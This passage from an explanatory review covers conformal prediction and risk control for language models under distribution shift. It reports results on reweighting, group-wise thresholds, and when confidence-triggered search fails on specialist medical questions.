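Papers on conformal prediction call this 90% "coverage", which here does not mean the share of questions answered. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the two guarantees also control different errors. Suppose a system answers only when its set contains a single option. If 40 of 100 questions get such a set, and the 10 sets that miss the correct answer are all among them, the sets meet the 90% target but a quarter of the answers are wrong. Saeed and colleagues tested this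 rule on shifted questions with a 90% target, and the average error rate among the answers was 24.5% for the smaller Qwen3 model and 12.1% for the larger one.

Both guarantees assume that the calibration and test questions are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. Questions drawn at random from one collection satisfy this. If the calibration questions are about history and the new one is about tax law, the new score is no longer equally likely to fall at each rank. If the model is worse at tax law, the score will tend to be high, and the set will leave out the right option more often than the guarantee allows.

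### Reweighting the calibration questions

One remedy is to give more weight to the calibration questions that resemble the new ones. The ideal weight of a question $x$ is

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

which is how much more common such a question is in the new domain than in the old one. A classifier can estimate this weight by learning to tell old questions from new ones. If there are equally many of both and the classifier gives an old question a 0.8 probability of being new, its weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The cutoff then comes from the weighted scores.

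With exact weights, the guarantee holds again if the mix of questions has changed but the right answer to each question has not. In practice, the weights can't be estimated exactly because text can vary in far too many ways. When the domains differ a lot, the new question's own weight can also become so large that the set includes every option.

In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) reduce both problems by computing the weights from embeddings and replacing the new question's weight with the largest weight of any calibration question. They tested 16 open models on all 272 ordered pairs of 17 MMLU subjects, fitting the cutoff on the first subject and testing it on the second.

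With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had pairs where the sets contained the right answer well under 90% of the time. For several models, the sets fell short of 90% in more than half of the pairs. Reweighting helped most where the shortfall was largest, but it made the sets modestly larger. Reweighting also needs a batch of unmarked questions from the new domain, and it no longer gives an unconditional guarantee. The proven bound falls below 90% by an amount that depends on how much the scores differ between similar-looking questions.

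The shortfall could be large for rare facts, because questions about obscure and famous people can have nearly the same embeddings but very different chances of being answered correctly. Lin and colleagues tested only multiple-choice exam questions, where the domain is easier to tell from the wording.

### Separate thresholds for separate groups

Guarantees can fail when the mix of questions changes, even if the calibration data included every type. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) chose a threshold for school science questions that was meant to keep risk below 10%. A third of the calibration questions were hard. When half of the test questions were hard instead, the share of trials in which risk exceeded 10% rose from 11% to 47% for Qwen3-4B and from 9% to 32% for Llama 3.1 8B.

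Most of these violations were probably small, since Qwen's average risk after the change was 9.9%. They disappeared for both models when each level of difficulty had its own threshold. Salem and colleagues sorted the questions by the same confidence that the threshold used, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% of trials for Qwen and 36% for Llama, while separate thresholds failed in 2%.

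The version that provides a guarantee for all groups at once lowered coverage from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama. It also requires a group label for each new question.

Salem and colleagues also moved thresholds between datasets. With a threshold fitted on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam-style test, Llama answered only 29% of the science questions, because the threshold was too strict for the easier set. Fitting the threshold on marked questions from the new set worked much better once there were enough of them. With 25 the system answered nothing, with 100 it answered 56%, and with 500 it answered 70%. For Qwen, keeping the old threshold but changing the prompt to ask for reasoning raised risk from 7% to 20%. A threshold fitted for one prompt or set of questions may therefore not suit another.

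Saeed and colleagues tested whether calibrating on several kinds of question gives some protection on kinds the system has never seen. They fitted thresholds on news topics, film reviews, true-or-false questions, school science and two other tasks. The test sets included MMLU, bank customers' messages with 77 possible categories, and questions with reordered or reworded options. The table shows how often risk exceeded a 10% target in 27 tests, covering nine test sets across three training runs.

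| Rule | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability, certified threshold | 15 | 5 |
| Answer only when the conformal set has one option | 14 | 9 |
| Learned score, certified threshold | 5 | 3 |

The learned score also uses the top option's lead over the second and the number of options, which probably helps because a probability of 0.5 means something different with 2 options than with 77. With this score, the smaller model answered 38% of the shifted questions and the larger one answered 56%. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for shifts absent from calibration, so these percentages only describe what was observed. At a target of 5%, their full system abstained on almost every question.

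No threshold could have helped the smaller model much on the bank messages or on a set of financial tweets. Even among the 5% of decisions it was most confident in, 30% to 60% were wrong.

### Specialist medical questions

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that ranking failed more completely in medicine. It tested a system that looks up documents only when the model is unsure, adding the five closest of 10,000 to the prompt. Qwen2.5-32B answered 500 questions from each of three multiple-choice tests: the American medical licensing exam, the medical part of MMLU-Pro, and MedXpertQA, which has ten options and requires specialist knowledge. Confidence was the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options.

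| Test | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing exam | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

On the two easier tests, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, and search made little difference. On the specialist questions, search raised accuracy by 11.2 points, but confidence identified wrong answers no better than chance. The paper attributes this to a missing signal rather than poor calibration, which would have been easier to fix.

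She and her colleagues tried five corrections, including a weighting based on the method of Lin and colleagues, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.507. Rescaling can't help because it keeps the answers in the same order, and that order carried no information about which were correct. Reweighting could show that the questions came from a new domain, but not which ones the model would get right. Four other signals, including stated confidence and agreement among five answers, had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.52 on 200 of the questions.

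Luck explains part of this. Suppose the model knew the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guessed at random among ten options on the rest. An accuracy of 14.8% would then mean

$$k+\frac{1-k}{10}=0.148$$

so $k$ is about 0.05, and nearly two thirds of the right answers would be lucky guesses. No signal can separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so even a perfect signal of what the model knew would have an AUROC of only about 0.68.

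Results from five larger models suggest that luck is not the whole explanation. They answered 200 questions from each test and stated their confidence.

| Model | Accuracy, licensing exam | Accuracy, MedXpertQA | AUROC, licensing exam | AUROC, MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 57.5% | 0.869 | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 45.0% | 0.842 | 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 31.0% | 0.815 | 0.532 |
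| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 41.0% | 0.542 | 0.408 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 30.5% | 0.461 | 0.493 |

Qwen3.7-Plus got more than half of the specialist questions right, so few of its right answers can have been lucky guesses, yet its AUROC was only 0.614. The AUROC fell sharply for the first three models in the table. For DeepSeek and Kimi, stated confidence already barely separated right answers from wrong ones on the licensing exam, although those figures are imprecise because each model got fewer than 20 of the 200 questions wrong.

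The size of the failure is uncertain. The AUROC for Qwen2.5-32B on MedXpertQA ranges from 0.39 to 0.52 across the paper's experiments, and the model answered so few questions correctly that chance could explain much of that variation. All the questions were multiple-choice. Still, the result agrees with Kale's test of local Marathi questions, where confidence stated before answering also had an AUROC close to 0.5.

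### Deciding when to search

Systems that search only when unsure rest on the idea that low confidence marks the questions where search helps. Confidence estimates the model's chance of being right from memory, $p_0$. The benefit of searching also depends on the chance of being right with search, $p_1$. If a right answer is worth $v$, searching pays when

$$v\,(p_1-p_0)>\text{cost of searching}$$

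On the medical part of MMLU-Pro, confidence predicted $p_0$ very well, but the documents did not help, so there was nothing to gain from choosing which questions to search. On MedXpertQA, the documents helped a lot on average, but confidence did not predict which questions would benefit. When She and colleagues tried every threshold on those questions, the best one sent all of them to search.

Developers can still make a good decision about whether to use search for the domain as a whole by having the system answer a few hundred marked questions with and without it and comparing the results. She and her colleagues recommend testing such systems on the hardest questions available and searching by default wherever nobody has checked the confidence signal. In medicine, they argue, a needless search usually does less harm than a missed fact.

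Searching by default carries some risk because search made some models less likely to abstain on questions with false premises. The number of searches a model can safely skip also depends on its size. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter model could answer more than 10% of search queries from memory without losing accuracy, but concluded that small models should always search.

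Commercial chatbots often choose for themselves whether to answer a question directly or search first. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested when these models use their search tools, and found that part of what looks like self-knowledge is sensitivity to how a question is worded. A model may therefore fail to search when it needs to, if an obscure question reads like ordinary trivia.
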